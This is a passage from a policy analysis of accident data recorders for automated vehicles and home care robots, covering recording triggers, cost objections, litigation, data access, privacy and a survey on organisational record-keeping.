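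The objection that triggers are unreliable is stronger than the objection about cost. Hundreds of recordings of ordinary braking make it hard to find the one that matters, and they could overwrite it on a recorder with limited space. But a recorder triggered only by collisions would not capture the near misses that regulators may want to learn from. A sensible compromise would be to keep full data after a collision and a much smaller record after hard braking.

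Regulators have already had one such argument over ordinary crash recorders, which are separate from the DSSAD. They wanted ten samples a second instead of two to help reconstruct accidents, while industry opposed the higher rate because of the work involved. The working group chose ten. At 20 metres per second, roughly the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, this reduces the distance a vehicle travels between samples from 10 metres to 2. The added detail takes little storage because the data consists mostly of short numbers.

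The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents American manufacturers, urged the US government to vote for the Global Technical Regulation but raised concerns about the overall cost of compliance. It pointed out that, according to the regulation's preamble, quantitative data on costs are lacking, and it expects the burden to fall hardest on small companies and newcomers. The regulation also requires audits, simulations and a documented safety case, so without cost figures nobody can say whether the recorder is a large part of that burden.

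### Records as evidence against their makers

The Alliance also worries about litigation. US courts can order companies to hand over a wide range of internal documents, and the Alliance fears that the extensive evidence from DSSAD data, incident reports and safety documents combined could create "an unprecedented legal burden". It wants the law to prevent internal safety analyses from counting as admissions of fault.

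There is a good case for protecting some analyses, since engineers may write less frankly if they know their memos will be read out in court. Like the case for protecting witness interviews, it doesn't extend to the recorder's data. The fear of litigation is a reason to make recording compulsory, because if it were voluntary, a company that stored more data than its competitors would also give more evidence to people suing it.

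### Who can get at the data

The UN rules address a problem in both the Cruise and Tesla cases, where the company held data that outsiders needed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes provisions requiring DSSAD data to be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a public standard. Data on when somebody switched the system on or off must also be available on the vehicle's display, though data protection may restrict access to the times.

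According to Sidley, the draft also required standard formats and required manufacturers to explain how to interpret the data. This would fix a weakness of the ethical black box draft, under which an investigator needs the manufacturer's private list to learn that decision 20 means "turn left".

But the provisions apply to data "whether stored on or off the vehicle", so the only copy can still be on the manufacturer's servers. A duty to make such data available would have put Tesla in breach when it told the victims' lawyers that it had none, but it wouldn't have given the lawyers another source for the data.

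The Alliance, by contrast, objects that the February draft gave access to "authorized entities" without defining them or specifying what legal process they would need and what safeguards would prevent misuse. The criticism is fair, and should worry victims as much as manufacturers. A company can argue that the term excludes a victim's family, and a police force can argue that it needs no warrant. The working group planned further guidance on access for July 2026.

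Insurers and motorists' organisations want access to vehicle data in general. Insurance Europe's *Empowering the European automotive ecosystem* objects to manufacturers' "gatekeeper position" and calls for a law that gives all companies in the market equal access. FIA European Bureau's *FIA EB welcomes Data Act and supports path towards sector specific legislation* points out that manufacturers can often decide what data a product retains because they control its design.

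Both groups have money at stake. The first estimates that a lack of regulation will cost independent repairers and similar businesses €26 billion a year by 2030, and the second estimates that manufacturers' control costs independent providers and consumers €65 billion a year. These estimates are too far apart to be good evidence of the amount, and they concern repairs and services more than accidents. Whatever the losses, a right to read the data is of little use if the manufacturer has chosen not to store it, so access rules work only alongside a minimum list of data that must be stored.

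### Bystanders and people at home

Lawmakers used to protect privacy by keeping identifying data out of crash recorders. The UN regulation on ordinary recorders, available from EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. A 2026 amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), would extend the exclusion to information about any user.

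A DSSAD can't work that way, because it must record when events happen so that investigators can establish who or what was driving at a given moment. Its images may also show pedestrians who never agreed to be recorded. The Alliance also warns that the draft would make some location data available through the vehicle's entertainment system, where the next person to borrow or buy the car might find it.

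The trigger partly addresses concerns about recording pedestrians, because they appear in the compulsory images only if a triggering event occurs within a few seconds of their passing the car. The vehicle's cameras film everyone else too, but the rule doesn't require the manufacturer to keep those images.

This reply works badly in a home. A care robot films the same few people every day, in their bedrooms and sometimes in distress. Recording only around a collision would have protected Rose's privacy but missed her fall, which the robot never detected. Continuous recording would have caught more, but it would have stored images of her whole day. One compromise is to record the robot's commands, its connection and its estimate of her position all the time, and to overwrite the images quickly. The investigators in her story used this kind of non-image data to identify the failing hub and the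 faulty sensors.

Deleting images can also make a system harder to check. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites a British court case about police face recognition. To protect privacy, the system deleted the pictures of people it didn't recognise, which made it harder to assess whether it treated different groups fairly. A robot that deletes every image in which it detects no one would likewise destroy the evidence of the people it failed to detect.

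### Why organisations keep records

Even a record that somebody made for safety can end up serving another purpose. Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about record-keeping at their organisations. They recruited them online, in 21 countries, and 87% reported that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Respondents could choose several reasons for keeping records:

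| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| To check that it works correctly or find faults | 65% |
| To provide support | 53% |
| To check that people use it appropriately | 51% |
| To monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| To comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

Only 18% of respondents agreed that the possible reuse of data was a concern for their record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations may not know enough to think critically about their records. Some respondents may also have had safeguards they trusted, and the survey results can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Few of the systems were likely to be robots, and most respondents had no more than five years' experience. Still, almost half used records to monitor staff, so reuse seems unlikely to be a remote danger.

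In Rose's building, the robot's log could show how long the cleaner spent in each flat. A manager might find that more useful from week to week than the state of the hub, and the cleaner might respond by switching the robot off during her visits. The survey gives some support for this concern, as 23 of the 100 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. Records altered like this would also mislead an accident investigator.

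Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful about documentation. However, the respondents included managers, and the employees being observed might have answered differently.

The Machinery Regulation protects most clearly against the reuse of logs, because its two logs exist only to show an authority that the machine complies. A retirement complex therefore couldn't rely on these clauses to check up on its cleaner, but nor could Rose's family rely on them to find out what happened to her. EU data protection law gives Rose a right to a copy of her personal data, which might include the robot's pictures and its estimates of her position. The copy wouldn't necessarily include the software version or the state of the hub. If Rose had died, her family could use this right only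 where national law passed it on to them.
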